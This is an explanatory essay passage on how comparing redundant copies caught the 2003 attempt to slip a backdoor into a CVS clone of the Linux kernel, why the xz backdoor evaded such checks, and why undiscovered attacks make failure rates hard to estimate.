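In November 2003, a comparison between two copies of the Linux kernel's source code stopped a deliberate fault. Developers kept the master copy in a system called BitKeeper, but there was also a clone in another system, CVS, because some people disliked BitKeeper. *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (Freedom to Tinker, 2013) explains that every change to the master included a reference to the record of its approval.

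At about 2 a.m. on 5 November, someone altered the clone directly. The two added lines could have given an ordinary user full control of a computer. Linux Today's *KernelTrap* reported that the log wrongly credited them to the kernel developer David Miller. About four hours later, a routine integrity check found that the lines were missing from the master, according to Route Fifty's *Effort to compromise Linux kernel foiled* (2003).

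The clone existed for convenience, and the check would have caught an accidental change just as well. It caught the attack because the two copies were supposed to be identical and the attacker had altered only one. As in double-compiling, any difference was enough to raise an alarm. Comparing two copies can't show which one is right, but the missing approval record showed which had been altered.

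An attacker who also altered the master, or got the change approved, would have passed the comparison. The xz backdoor had this advantage because it came from the project that all the distributors copied. The clone was also a less valuable target than the master. CNCF's *Linux Kernel CVS Repository Hack* rates the impact as low because developers did not normally submit changes to the clone, so the lines would probably have reached only people who took their code from it.

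### Cases that nobody has found

We can't estimate from these cases how often redundancy fails against an opponent, because we know only about the attacks that someone discovered. One known backdoor like the one in xz suggests about two in total if people discover half of them, but about a hundred if they discover one in a hundred. The known cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers, such as one whose backdoor makes logins noticeably slow.

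The Rowhammer experiments are better in this respect because the researchers reported how many devices they tested. Still, the finding that 24 of 30 modules were vulnerable comes from laboratory attacks on one manufacturer's products, and it doesn't measure how many people carry out such attacks. Error logs may not reveal these attacks either, since the A6000 logged its wrong correction of a triple flip as an ordinary corrected error.
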